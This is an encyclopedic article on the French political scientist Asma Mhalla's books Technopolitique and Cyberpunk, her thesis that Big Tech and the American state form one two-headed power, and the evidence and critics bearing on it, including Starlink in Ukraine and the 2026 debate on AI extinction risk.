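# Asma Mhalla's "Technopolitique": her thesis on AI and Big Tech power, and its French critics

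## Who Asma Mhalla is and how her argument reached the public

Asma Mhalla (born 1984) is a French-Tunisian political scientist who writes about the political power of large technology firms. French readers know her mainly for two essays, *Technopolitique* (2024) and *Cyberpunk* (2025). Her central claim is that the United States now exercises power partly through the largest American technology firms, in war and in peace, and that these firms escape democratic control. She calls them "BigTech" and treats them as political actors as well as companies. She calls their partner the "BigState", a strong state, chiefly the American one, that extends its power through these firms. Technopolitics (*technopolitique*) is her term for the study of the two as parts of one political and ideological system.

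Mhalla was a teacher, a commentator and a radio presenter on these subjects before she published a book about them.

### From banking to digital policy

Mhalla grew up in Tunis and came to France to study. She graduated from ESCP Business School in Paris and worked in investment banking at BNP Paribas until 2016. The French radio station RTL covered this part of her career in a portrait on 10 April 2024. Her first essay on digital policy appeared in the *Huffington Post* and led to a collaboration with Bernard Harcourt, an American legal and political theorist whose work had drawn her to the subject. Her American publisher, Seven Stories Press, says on its author page for her that she has also written about the politics and economics of the digital age in *Le Monde* and on the blogging platform Medium.

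On 7 December 2022, the French National Assembly's committee on cultural affairs and education heard two witnesses, Mhalla and Gilles Babinet, on the right to information in the digital world. Babinet was co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital questions. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of the committee (2022) describes Mhalla as a specialist in the political and geopolitical stakes of digital technology who taught at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political science, and at the École polytechnique, the engineering school.

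In its press sheet for *Technopolitique* (2024), Seuil describes her as a doctor of political studies, a researcher at the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique (a joint laboratory of the EHESS, a graduate school for the social sciences, and the CNRS, the national research body) and an adviser to institutions on technology policy. Seven Stories Press, another of her publishers, also lists a research fellowship at New York University, which Mhalla dates to 2026 on her Substack profile. These descriptions come from Mhalla and her publishers, and French critics dispute her standing as an expert, among other things.

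### The books

Seuil released *Technopolitique* on 23 February 2024 at €19.90. The subtitle, *Comment la technologie fait de nous des soldats*, means "how technology makes soldiers of us". The publisher classed the book as a "document", the French book trade's label for topical non-fiction, and promoted it as a strong and disturbing thesis about a new world order. The first edition has 275 pages, of which about the last dozen are notes, according to the catalogue of the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the French defence ministry's digital libraries.

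A paperback and an Italian edition, *Tecnopolitica*, followed in 2025. Heos.it's notice of the Italian edition, dated 12 March, lists add editore of Turin as the publisher and Chiara Bongiovanni as the translator. In her introduction to *Tecnopolitica*, Mhalla writes that she offers not "the technical reflection of an expert" but a global vision that is political and "necessarily subjective", and she accepts the risk of being wrong. Seuil's publicity, by contrast, presents her as a specialist and the essay as closely argued, so readers who start with it will expect a different kind of evidence from those who start with the introduction.

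*Cyberpunk*, subtitled *Le nouveau système totalitaire* ("the new totalitarian system"), came out in September 2025. Seuil's *Rentrée non fiction 2025* (2025) lists it among the essays for the *rentrée*, the autumn season in which French publishers bring out their main titles, alongside books by the historian Ivan Jablonka and the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman. In 2026 it won the €5,000 Prix de la Contre-Allée. According to the Institut histoire et lumières de la pensée's announcement *Asma Mhalla, prix de la Contre-Allée 2026* (2026), a jury of nine people from literary and intellectual life chose it by an absolute majority in the second round of voting.

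Penguin Random House, which handles the American edition of her second book, *Cyberpunk*, says it has sold more than 50,000 copies since its French release. This is the only sales figure on record for either book. It is a large number for a political essay in France, but it comes from copy written to sell the translation. Apple Books' page for *Cyberpunk* carries the same sentence word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. Seven Stories Press calls both books bestsellers but gives no sales figure for *Technopolitique*.

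The 192-page English edition, *Cyberpunk: The New Totalitarianism*, is due from Seven Stories Press on 9 March 2027. Apple Books lists two versions of the essay dated 2026, one titled *Ciberpunk*, and a 2026 Italian title, *Resistere ai tempi oscuri* ("Resisting dark times"). The Italian entry gives only a title and year, which is too little to count it as a third book by Mhalla.

Not all foreign reception has been warm. On 17 July 2026 the Slovenian weekly *Mladina* ran Tobias Becker's article *Možgani na povodcu* ("Brains on a leash"), which presented *Cyberpunk* as a warning against technological fascism. Becker said the essay was one of those books that leave a reader unsure whether they are a masterstroke or complete nonsense. He called it a crazy theory for a world that is going crazy.

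### Radio, press and newsletter

In her early appearances, Mhalla commented on current events. On 9 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the French-language broadcaster TV5 Monde published an interview with her under a headline saying that Ukraine had won the information war. The claim concerned one moment in one conflict, and a news interview leaves little room for a broader argument.

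In the summer of 2023, Mhalla produced and presented *CyberPouvoirs* ("cyber-powers"), a series on France Inter, the main general-interest station of French public radio. As the host rather than a guest, she could choose the subjects and return to them from one programme to the next. Six months later, Seuil used the series to introduce her to booksellers, saying it had attracted a good deal of notice but giving no audience figure.

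The launch of *Technopolitique* then brought a run of interviews, at least five in under two months. Each took one piece of the argument:

- *Madame Figaro*, the women's magazine of the daily *Le Figaro*, on 19 February 2024: Elon Musk is no clown, and people should take him seriously as a geopolitical actor of the first rank.
- *L'Echo*, a Belgian business daily, on 2 March: technology is militarising democracies.
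- France Inter, on 26 March: talk of "screens" in general means nothing, because everything depends on how people use them.
- *La Tribune*, a French business paper, on 3 April: the individual, until now a consumer and a producer of data, may become a target.
- RTL, on 10 April: the portrait of her career.

The remark about screens suggests that Mhalla is not against technology as such. The other headlines are starker, and someone who read only those would have seen several alarming statements but little of the reasoning that connects them. She meant the book to supply that reasoning. She calls its approach a "system-vision" and says that no single discipline or point of view can cover the whole subject.

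Her newsletter, *Dangerous Ideas*, is the least constrained of these outlets and appears to be small. Her Substack profile showed a little over 2,800 subscribers at the start of October 2026, while her American distributor claims 50,000 buyers for *Cyberpunk*. In the newsletter, Mhalla writes in the first person, with jokes and some swearing, and goes beyond her usual subjects. She wrote the issue of 20 September 2026, *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?* (Mhalla, 2026), during a speaking tour that had taken her to Madrid, Milan and Brussels. In it, she admits that she had until then spoken in public only on matters where she felt she had the standing to do so.

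Mhalla then compares that month's alarm about AI with the rise of nationalist parties: 43.8 per cent for the AfD in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September, about 7.5 per cent in Italy for Roberto Vannacci's new party, Futuro Nazionale, and between 34 and 36 per cent for Marine Le Pen in first-round polls for the French presidency. She sees the same private fear in both, that the future may have no place for oneself, but denies that AI makes anyone vote for these parties. She finds this fear in the word "replacement", which people now use about both jobs and nations. She keeps the two uses apart because the "great replacement" is an ethnic theory with its own ideological history, while the replacement of an employee by software is an observable economic change.

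This is an interpretation of a public mood, and dates that fall close together are weak support for it. She does cite one survey, the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which only 6 per cent of French respondents expected the next generation to be better off, the lowest share among the 28 countries surveyed. The figure supports her account of French pessimism but does not show how much of that pessimism has to do with AI.

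### What "technopolitics" meant before her

Mhalla adopted a word that was already in use. She explains that from about 2010, writers in English, and occasionally in French, used "technopolitics" to mean citizens' command of digital tools, especially social networks, for political mobilisation. They associated the word with the empowerment of citizens. In this sense, people who organise a protest through a messaging group practise technopolitics.

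The historian Gabrielle Hecht had used the term earlier, in *The Radiance of France* (1998), for the way French engineers and officials pursued political goals through the design of nuclear reactors. Her meaning is closer to Mhalla's than the activists' is, because the actors are institutions and the technology's design is itself partly political.

Mhalla uses "technopolitics" to mean the effort to understand large political and ideological systems. The word once referred to something citizens do, but in her usage it names a field of study centred on the people who run firms, armies and governments. She wants the field to draw on economics, law, philosophy, political theory, international relations and history, because Big Tech is a hybrid that none of these can describe alone. She credits researchers in the United States with having already started this work, and adds the label and a thesis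 about what unifies the field.

Mhalla's thesis, which she calls Total Technology, is that current technology carries a political project of unlimited power and control. She includes this thesis in her account of what technopolitics studies, so her definition of the field already contains part of her conclusion. Someone can accept that scholars should study technology firms and states together and still doubt that one project drives them all.

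### Technocritique, solutionism, sovereignty and existential risk

French readers met this redefinition with an established tradition in mind, *technocritique*, the social and political criticism of technology. In France this tradition owes much to Jacques Ellul, who argued in the 1950s that technique had become a force with its own logic, beyond the control of those who use it. Mhalla writes that technopolitics does not descend from traditional technocritique, "or at least not only", and she warns against confusing technocritique with technophobia, the fear or hatred of machines. She still wants progress in science, knowledge and justice.

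Mhalla does not side with techno-solutionism either, the belief that better technology is the main answer to political and social problems. A techno-solutionist would respond to lies on social networks by asking for a better filter. Mhalla titles one part of her chapter on cognitive war, conflict that targets what people perceive and believe, "The dead end of moderation", and she looks for political remedies: new rights, new institutions and a different idea of citizenship.

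Mhalla's case against Big Tech depends on the concept of sovereignty. The term usually means a state's final authority to make and enforce rules on its own territory, which nobody else at home or abroad can overrule. In *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps mais fait du management*, an interview with *Souveraine Tech*, a French publication on technology and sovereignty, the interviewer called it "supreme power". Mhalla declined the phrase because it could justify a drift towards total power. She defined sovereignty as a people's capacity to determine itself, under agreed rules and within a given political order such as representative democracy. She added that elected politicians exercise it by delegation and often forget that they do.

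The definition of sovereignty determines what counts as losing it. If sovereignty is supreme power, a technology firm threatens it only by defying the state. But if it is the self-determination of a people, a government and a firm that work together can also damage it if citizens have no say in what they do. Mhalla needs the second definition because she holds that Big Tech and the American state mostly reinforce each other.

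Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its future. The subject received heavy news coverage in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Mhalla replied that she was not a data scientist, had no idea of the exact probability and was content to suspend judgement. As a political scientist, she preferred to ask how the fear affects a society and which forms of power it makes attractive.

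That answer fits Mhalla's promise in her first book to avoid apocalyptic tones and calm "prefabricated panic". The packaging of her books is more alarming. The subtitle of *Technopolitique* is about people becoming soldiers, and the publisher's summary of *Cyberpunk*, which the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense reproduce, includes the lines "you will not be augmented. You will be programmed."

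## The argument: Big Tech and the American state as one power with two heads

*Technopolitique* starts from a property of current machines and ends with a claim about who governs. That claim is much harder to prove than the steps before it.

### How the two heads grew together

Mhalla begins with what she calls technologies of hyper-speed, such as AI, social networks and satellites. In an interview with *Politique Internationale*, a French foreign-affairs review, she describes them as "dual" because they serve civilian and military ends that constantly interact. Dual use is an old idea, but one network can now serve both ends at the same moment. The satellite service that brings broadband to a farm also relays a drone pilot's video, and both customers depend on the same company.

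Whoever owns such a network gains several kinds of power at once, which Mhalla groups in a "triptych": financial power together with power over users, diplomatic power, and military firepower. The six largest American technology firms took in nearly $2 trillion in 2024. Their power over users comes from data. Companies used to study markets and population groups, she told *Politique Internationale*, but those who hold today's data can examine individuals so closely that they become "almost entomologists". Her example of diplomatic power is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who toured the world in 2023 to promote ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, supports her point about firepower, reporting that private companies increasingly supply command and control, reconnaissance and analysis, which states once kept to themselves.

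The American state needs these firms because of its rivalry with China. In her earlier interview with Souveraine Tech, Mhalla called the largest American platforms the country's "armed wings" in that rivalry. She also said that states have run short of money and technical skill, so they hand projects to private suppliers and then cannot do without them.

Mhalla does not conclude that the state is withering. One heading in *Technopolitique* reads "The state is dead, long live the Big State!" In *Politique Internationale*, she defined Big States as those that work closely with Big Tech and, above all, use technology on a massive scale to pursue power. China qualifies too, and she finds the American and Chinese models very similar, though she lists only Russia, China and, in some respects, India as techno-authoritarian.

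The result is Mhalla's new Leviathan. Thomas Hobbes used that name in 1651 for a sovereign to whom people surrender the right to govern themselves in return for protection. He insisted that the sovereign's authority could not be divided, but Mhalla's Leviathan has two heads. Seuil calls the ties between them "ambivalent" because the firms are central to American power against China but also disrupt democracy.

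Citizens can lose even if neither the state nor Big Tech defeats the other. The government gets cheap mass surveillance, and the firm gets contracts and political backing. Voters can remove only the government, and they see little of what it arranges with the firm. The thesis is most persuasive on this point. Government contracts and the firms' role in war are good evidence for the early steps of the argument. To show that two organisations with different interests amount to one power, Mhalla also needs cases in which they disagreed.

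### Total Technology

Mhalla's idea of Total Technology, the political project she sees in current technology, began as a description of Elon Musk. In *Musk 3t* (2022), an essay first published in the review *Le Grand Continent*, she summed up his system in three Ts: economic trolling, total technology and technopolitics. She argued that Musk wanted to see and capture everything in order to control everything. His Starlink satellites would cover the planet, and his purchase of Twitter would be the first step toward an "everything app" modelled on China's WeChat, a closed system in which one company handles every digital service and constantly collects data.

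Mhalla compared the whole system to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. The comparison fits the app better than the satellites, because Starlink relays internet traffic and does not photograph the ground.

By 2024 she had extended the idea from Musk to technology in general. She expands it again in *Cyberpunk*, where the aim of Total Technology is now control "of time and space" (German edition, quoted in the Leipziger Zeitung, 2026). But Musk's plans are evidence only of what he wants. To extend the claim to Apple or Nvidia, Mhalla would need their plans as well, or an argument that the technology pushes every owner in the same direction. She devotes a chapter to the ideologies of Silicon Valley.

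### Cognitive war and the citizen as soldier

The subtitle's claim that technology makes soldiers of people depends on the idea of cognitive war, in which an adversary tries to change what a population believes and can reach anyone with a phone. The publisher, Seuil, says that brains have become the ultimate battlefield and that people are soldiers whether they like it or not. Mhalla's chapter on the subject covers play as a weapon, conspiracy movements and information as a matter of national security. She told *Politique Internationale* that influencers often start with a small and playful circle, then extend their reach very quickly, "with less avowed aims".

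A person can be a soldier in this war as both a target and a carrier of manipulation. Someone who forwards a fabricated video does a propagandist's work without pay or orders. The last chapter of *Technopolitique* also uses the terms "citizen-soldier" and "human iron dome", the latter after Israel's missile-defence system. The dome image suggests a more hopeful role, in which the population protects its democracy by resisting manipulation.

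This works as a metaphor for how exposed people are, but taking it literally is dangerous because the laws of war let an enemy kill soldiers and forbid attacks on civilians. Exposure to propaganda also does not prove persuasion. In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers to Twitter feeds from the 2016 American election and found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and one election, before generative AI, but it shows that Mhalla has to demonstrate the effect of cognitive war rather than infer it from the attempt.

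### Her remedies

Some of Mhalla's remedies are personal. She doubts that governments could ration screen time and instead recommends "cognitive hygiene", which means waiting a few seconds before reacting to a piece of content and asking whether it is valid, where it comes from and what it is for. She adds that young people are not equally exposed and that schools have to teach these reflexes.

In the final chapter of *Technopolitique*, Mhalla calls for "co-governance", in which public authorities and firms share decisions, organised around a broader form of sovereignty with more solidarity. She also suggests that Big Tech could be treated as public infrastructure. Railways and electricity grids with that status usually have to provide access and continuous service under public oversight, even when they are privately owned. The new rights she wants fit with the "cognitive freedom" that she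 sets beside cognitive security in the chapter on cognitive war.

*Musk 3t* had already supplied some working parts for such a programme:

- outside control of the internal governance of firms that are critical to the public interest, with a clear division of roles between them and the state;
- separate oversight and traceable funding for military and civilian uses of the same technology;
- several suppliers for each vital service, so that a state can survive the failure of one company or one man;
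- a debate on the responsibility of opinion leaders for what they say in public.

In the *Souveraine Tech* interview, Mhalla proposed a "mixed" sovereignty for France. The country would work with Big Tech where useful, keep strategic assets and core state functions under its own control, and acquire skills from its partners over 20 to 30 years. It would also stop spreading money thinly across many small companies and concentrate on a few fields such as space, biotechnology and advanced robotics.

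Mhalla's own thesis creates a difficulty for the infrastructure proposal. If the state is one head of the Leviathan, giving it more control over the other may only strengthen the Leviathan. Verfassungsblog's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025) raises the same problem and suggests that state oversight may not be enough without democracy inside the corporations.

Mhalla's answer is "symbiotic" democracy, though she also uses symbiosis to describe the threat. She defines it as an organic fusion of things that survive and evolve together, and warns that it is more radical and more dangerous than a simple overlap. Her proposal makes sense if citizens join Big Tech and the state as a third party with real powers, which fits her view of sovereignty as self-determination.

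### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, is the best test of the thesis because the interests of the company and the American state diverged during a war. Bremmer (2025) reports in *The Technopolar Paradox* that SpaceX delivered thousands of terminals within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and switched on the service free of charge. Mhalla adds that Ukraine had asked for the service and that the American administration approved.

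Kyiv could request coverage and distribute terminals to its troops. Washington could pay or refuse to pay, and it could apply its sanctions and export laws. Only SpaceX operated the network and could set, area by area, where terminals would work.

The first open dispute was over money. In October 2022 CNN revealed a letter in which SpaceX put the cost at about $20 million a month and asked the Pentagon to cover the next 12 months. CNN also reported SpaceX figures showing that most of the terminals were not outright gifts, since governments and other donors had paid all or part of the price of about 85 per cent of them. Musk dropped the request within days, and the Pentagon signed a contract in 2023. For Mhalla, the episode showed "codependence", since the Pentagon relied on Musk for part of its chain of services and he needed its funding.

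Musk made a graver decision in September 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had stopped the attack by secretly telling engineers to turn off coverage there. Isaacson corrected this within days of the first extracts, as coverage had never been active in the area. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred him from activating the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

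The Crimean story is weaker than most people remember, because refusing to extend a service is a lesser act than cutting it off in mid-operation. For almost two years the correction seemed to settle the matter. Then, in July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was retaking territory. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian military official said that an encirclement of Russian troops failed as a result. This allegation is more serious, but Reuters relied on three anonymous people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without saying which parts.

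Washington then bought back some control over Starlink. *The New York Times* reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon's deal for 400 to 500 new terminals let it decide where they worked inside Ukraine. By February 2025 the American state was using Ukraine's dependence on Starlink as leverage. Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access, which Musk denied. In early 2026 Musk cut Russian forces' access to the network, depriving Moscow of a crucial resource, according to *Avec Starlink, l'impact démesuré d'Elon Musk* (Paul, 2026).

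On this record, a private owner made at least one decision, and possibly two, about the reach of a military operation without instructions from his own government. There is no known case of SpaceX defying a direct American order about Ukraine.

### Testing the claim of quasi-sovereign power

Theresa Reinold, a scholar at the French business school EDHEC, defends the term "quasi-sovereign" as a literal description. In a 2026 EDHEC interview titled *Theresa Reinold*, she divides sovereignty into control over territory and political independence from outside powers, and names firms that affect each. Google Maps shows disputed borders differently to users in different countries, Starlink can tip the balance of a war, and TikTok's ranking of posts may influence elections. Her closest historical parallel is the British East India Company. Even so, she says such firms do not replace states "for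 now".

Her list mixes cases where companies perform a state's functions with cases where they take its decisions. Arms makers and mercenaries have served governments for centuries without becoming sovereign, and much of the reconnaissance and analysis that the Carnegie Endowment describes is contract work of this kind. The refusal over Crimea, however, was a case of a company taking a state's decision. So was Starlink's restoration of the internet in Iran after the regime had cut it, which Courrier international's *Avec Starlink, Musk fait d'Internet un instrument politique à sa guise* (2026) recounts. Google's borders are a weaker example, since Reinold herself says that the company often draws them to suit local governments.

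The best evidence against the view that Big Tech and the American state are one power comes from June 2026. The AI company Anthropic had already fallen out with the government after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 12 June it announced that the government had ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed there was a misunderstanding, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. It still shut the models down for everyone, and Amazon's cloud service withdrew them in every region at its request, according to The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting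 foreign access* (2026). The restrictions lasted about three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners.

Anthropic could refuse a customer, even an army, but it could not keep its product on sale against a Commerce Department order.

Foreign law also constrains these firms. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mhalla herself told *Souveraine Tech* that France could legally stop a foreign digital service if it accepted the consequences.

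*Europe's Tech Sovereignty Efforts* (Verdi, 2026) describes new European Commission measures against technological coercion by the American government and American firms together. In Mhalla's argument, that government and those firms are the two heads of one power.

Inside the United States, too, the state and the tech companies depend on each other. *Infrastructural Capture*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that Washington increasingly relies on private systems to perform core executive functions. When Donald Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA uses to reach the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his.

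Mhalla's position on whether firms rival the state or extend it has shifted. In *Musk 3t*, she placed Big Tech companies on a "functional continuum" with their home state, as auxiliaries of varying strength, and wrote that they are not "parallel states". She argued that Washington kept final authority through law, taxes, subsidies and contracts. *Technopolitique* presents them as alter egos of the Big States, which brings them closer to equals. Penguin Random House says that in *Cyberpunk* Big Tech "constitutes a parallel sovereignty". That is almost the phrase she had rejected, although the wording is the publisher's.

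Mhalla's argument can become impossible to refute, because a firm that obeys the state counts as its armed wing and a firm that disobeys counts as a quasi-sovereign. She came close to this in 2022, after Musk suggested that Taiwan become a special zone under Chinese control and China granted Tesla tax relief three days later. She allowed that Musk might have been serving his own interests, but then proposed that the United States was keeping a small foothold in China through him. She offered this only as a hypothesis, but if his remark can count as a service to Washington, it is hard to imagine a remark that could not.

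Two narrower claims can be tested. If the firms extend the state, they should give way when Washington issues a clear order on something it cares about. Anthropic did. A firm that defied such an order for months and kept its contracts would be strong evidence against the claim. If the firms also hold power of their own, they should sometimes make decisions about war without instructions and without penalty. The refusal over Crimea fits, unless records show that Washington dictated it. The evidence so far favours Mhalla's 2022 view: firms can make these decisions until the state steps in, which it often does late.

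### What *Cyberpunk* changes

Mhalla wrote her second book, *Cyberpunk*, after Trump had returned to office and put Musk in charge of cutting the federal administration. In it, she renamed her monster the "Dileviathan". The *Leipziger Zeitung* quotes her defining it as a "dystopian fusion of the disintegrated and reconstituted state and the mega-corporations". Seuil, the book's publisher, describes Trump and Musk as a two-headed creature in which one runs the show and the other codes the system.

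*Technopolitique* described a partnership that democratic institutions might still govern, but in *Cyberpunk* that partnership has become the regime. "We are not experiencing a crisis of democracy", Mhalla writes, but sliding into a new regime that is both "state and private". C. H. Beck, her German publisher, uses this passage to present the book. In her account, the state dismantles its own agencies and rules in order to control more, while private platforms and AI systems take over watching and steering people.

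In her review for the Croatian journal *Anali Hrvatskog politološkog društva*, the political scientist Erika Pirić (2025) explains how Mhalla arrives at the term "totalitarian". Mhalla traces an ideology from the British philosopher Nick Land and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who favour hierarchy over democracy, to Vice-President J. D. Vance and Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. She also draws on Hannah Arendt, the theorist of totalitarianism, to identify three echoes of historical fascism in the United States: the merging of party and state, a fascination with technology, and a sense of collective humiliation.

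Mhalla sees Trump's version of fascism as a "simulacrum" rather than a return to the 1930s. The term comes from the philosopher Jean Baudrillard and means a copy without an original. Trump's version imitates the signs of fascism using the methods of reality television, and she treats it as a transition to a totalitarian order that technology makes possible. Citéphilo, a philosophy festival in Lille, asked in its notice for her talk whether technofascism had already given way to the next stage.

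The new thesis is bolder and easier to contradict. Trump and Musk fell out three months before the book appeared, which counts against the thesis if the regime depends on their alliance, but much less if it depends on the infrastructure. The order against Anthropic fits the older book better, since a government that can shut down a leading AI model within hours has not been absorbed by the corporations. Anthropic's earlier refusal to serve the military on the government's terms is also hard to reconcile with a complete totalitarian system.

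Mhalla describes a slide into a total system, but she thinks it can still be resisted. Pirić reports that she treats "cognitive freedom" as the new front of resistance and names journalism, the courts and the universities as democracy's first defences. Her advice depends on all three still being able to act independently, which they could not do if the system were already total.

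## Her view of AI: neither salvation nor extinction as the main question

In both books, Mhalla treats AI as part of how power works. She says little about how a model learns or reasons and focuses on who builds it, who pays for it and what stories its makers tell. French critics doubt that she knows the technology well enough, but most of her claims about AI concern the people involved with it.

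### AI as infrastructure

Chapter 3 of *Technopolitique* covers the cultural and ideological battles of Silicon Valley. Mhalla opens it under the heading "AI is already here and the world has not collapsed". In later headings she refers to a "Marx 4.0" and asks whether Big Tech's irrationality lies ahead. She also poses the question "An Oppenheimer moment?", after the physicist who directed the making of the first atomic bomb and later pressed for international control of nuclear energy. Christopher Nolan, whose film about Oppenheimer came out in July 2023, said that leading AI researchers were using the phrase about themselves.

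On 15 May 2024, three months after the book came out, she made much of the same case to the foreign affairs committee of France's Assemblée nationale, whose *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2024) records her testimony. She asked the deputies to keep a cool head amid "sometimes hysterical" talk and to take apart the "narratives" about AI, some of which came from Silicon Valley. She said the underlying geopolitical issue was simply the rivalry between the United States and China, especially over military systems. In her view, AI is an infrastructure before it is a tool, because political, military and economic life increasingly rests on it.

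She therefore looks at AI along its supply chain. The chain begins with advanced chips, many of them made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Washington restricts sales of these chips in order to slow China down. Data centres and cloud services come next, and American law can reach the data foreigners store there. The models themselves carry values. Mhalla recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress in May 2023 that spreading ChatGPT would help protect Western democratic values, which she took to mean American values.

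Mhalla's most extreme example is war. She cited Lavender and Habsora, programs that the Israeli army has used to select targets in Gaza. She said such software revives the old dream of the "surgical strike" but can literally become a weapon of mass destruction, depending on how much collateral damage its users accept. Humans are responsible for this catastrophe, because an officer decides how many civilian deaths are tolerable and the software applies that decision to many targets.

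Mhalla does discuss loss of control over machines, mainly on the battlefield. *Technopolitique* has a passage on "military singularity", a term strategists use for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. She told the deputies she feared that governments would regulate autonomous weapons only after an accident and a scandal. But when the interviewer in Politique Internationale's *The proper uses of technology* asked what new risks the century's "technological shock" involved, she named micro-targeting, hyper-speed and the rise of Big Tech, which all concern what people do with machines.

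### Against salvation by technology

In the book, "Marx 4.0" is the promise that AI will make everyone comfortable. In her testimony, Mhalla said that Altman and Elon Musk were reinventing Marx as a good-natured post-capitalism. In her account, AI would create the wealth, and the two men would give people a universal basic income to keep the social peace while they themselves went off to conquer the universe. Marx wanted workers to own the means of production, but under this plan the current owners would keep them. She called the pair *hurluberlus*, roughly "crackpots", but warned the deputies to be careful because the two men had billions and could raise as much again.

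Her summary is unfair to Altman on one point. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed a public fund, financed by taxes on large companies and land, through which the state would pay every adult citizen. Her worry about ownership still holds, though, because a government that depends on taxes from a few AI firms has a strong reason to protect them.

She finds the same way of thinking in governments. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images. Mhalla called this "techno-legal solutionism", because people can hack such marks or get around them. She wanted the deputies to decide first what kind of society they were aiming for, and then ask which software would help. She still expected AI to complement human work in fields such as health care, and she told the committee more than once not to demonise Big Tech.

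Mhalla was less alarmed about jobs than the other witness, Charles Thibout, a researcher at the French foreign-policy institute IRIS. He cited the International Monetary Fund for a net loss of 60 per cent of jobs in the United States and 70 per cent in Britain. Mhalla replied that automation in Germany and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s had not brought mass unemployment, and gave a figure of 5 per cent from the International Labour Organization. Both witnesses overstated what their figures showed, because the two organisations had estimated how many jobs AI might affect or could automate, not how many would disappear on balance.

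The committee's chairman, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, raised a better objection. He said that studies might well find little destruction so far, but the technology was changing so quickly that its effects could accelerate at a time no one could predict. The same objection applies to the heading about the world not having collapsed, which was true in 2024 but is weak evidence about a technology that has changed so much since.

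Mhalla read the politics of the industry more accurately. Six months before Donald Trump won re-election, she told the deputies that part of the American technology elite was beginning to lean towards the alt-right, a far-right movement. In a study of techno-solutionism for Ifri, the French institute of international relations, Pajot (2025) describes the spectacular rise of Silicon Valley's most radical figures when Trump returned to office.

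### The newsletter of 20 September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the most prominent story about AI had changed from comfort to extinction. On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. Some researchers put the odds at 10 or 20 per cent, others far higher. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off the panic.

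Eleven days later, in the subtitle of her newsletter, Mhalla called this a new bout of "collective hysteria". She is more careful in the newsletter itself, where she accepts that people at the heart of the industry "sincerely" think advanced AI could kill humanity before the end of the decade. She reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, said after a briefing in Congress that there was "perhaps a year" to put safeguards in place before AI became much harder to control. She also notes that the industry's leaders disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow down, Altman wants more supervision, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejects a coordinated slowdown.

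Mhalla suspends judgement on the odds of extinction. She sets aside what she calls prophecies with percentages and recommends the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts backed by some 30 governments. She writes "We can work with that" about three of its findings: current systems lack some of the capabilities that a loss-of-control scenario would require, several relevant capabilities are improving fast, and experts remain deeply divided about the odds.

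Mhalla is agnostic about the risk of extinction from AI, but she criticizes how fear of it affects politics. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, sounds closer to dismissing the risk outright in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), where she makes the claim in the title. Mhalla jokes that having scientists explain that machines might eliminate us is not the best marketing for the future she has seen.

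The word "hysteria" in the newsletter subtitle is still a problem, because calling a reaction hysterical usually implies that it is out of proportion to the danger, and Mhalla says she cannot estimate this danger. But she uses the word freely. In her 2024 testimony, she spoke of "hystérisation" in the contest between the United States and China over chips, which she considers entirely real. She probably means that the debate has become overheated, though the subtitle doesn't explain this.

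Mhalla thinks the fear of AI is really about who will own the infrastructure, who will control the systems, and who will still be able to claim any control at all. She also sees a class element, because AI has reached writing, coding and analysis, and educated people who spent 30 years telling factory workers to adapt now have to adapt themselves.

Mhalla connects this fear to what she calls retrofuturism, which combines advanced technology with dreams of order, borders and a golden age. One of her images is a Tesla on a road in 1955. She draws on the historian Jeffrey Herf, whose *Reactionary Modernism* (1984) studied Germans between the wars who loved modern machines but rejected much of the Enlightenment. She concludes that technology is not inherently progressive. People who fear that the future has no place for them may therefore welcome leaders who promise both advanced technology and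 the old order.

Mhalla finds the word "replacement" in talk of both jobs and nations, but it was already used in the debate about extinction. In May, Victor Storchan's *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (2026) introduced French readers to Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who says we are creating something able to replace or even destroy us.

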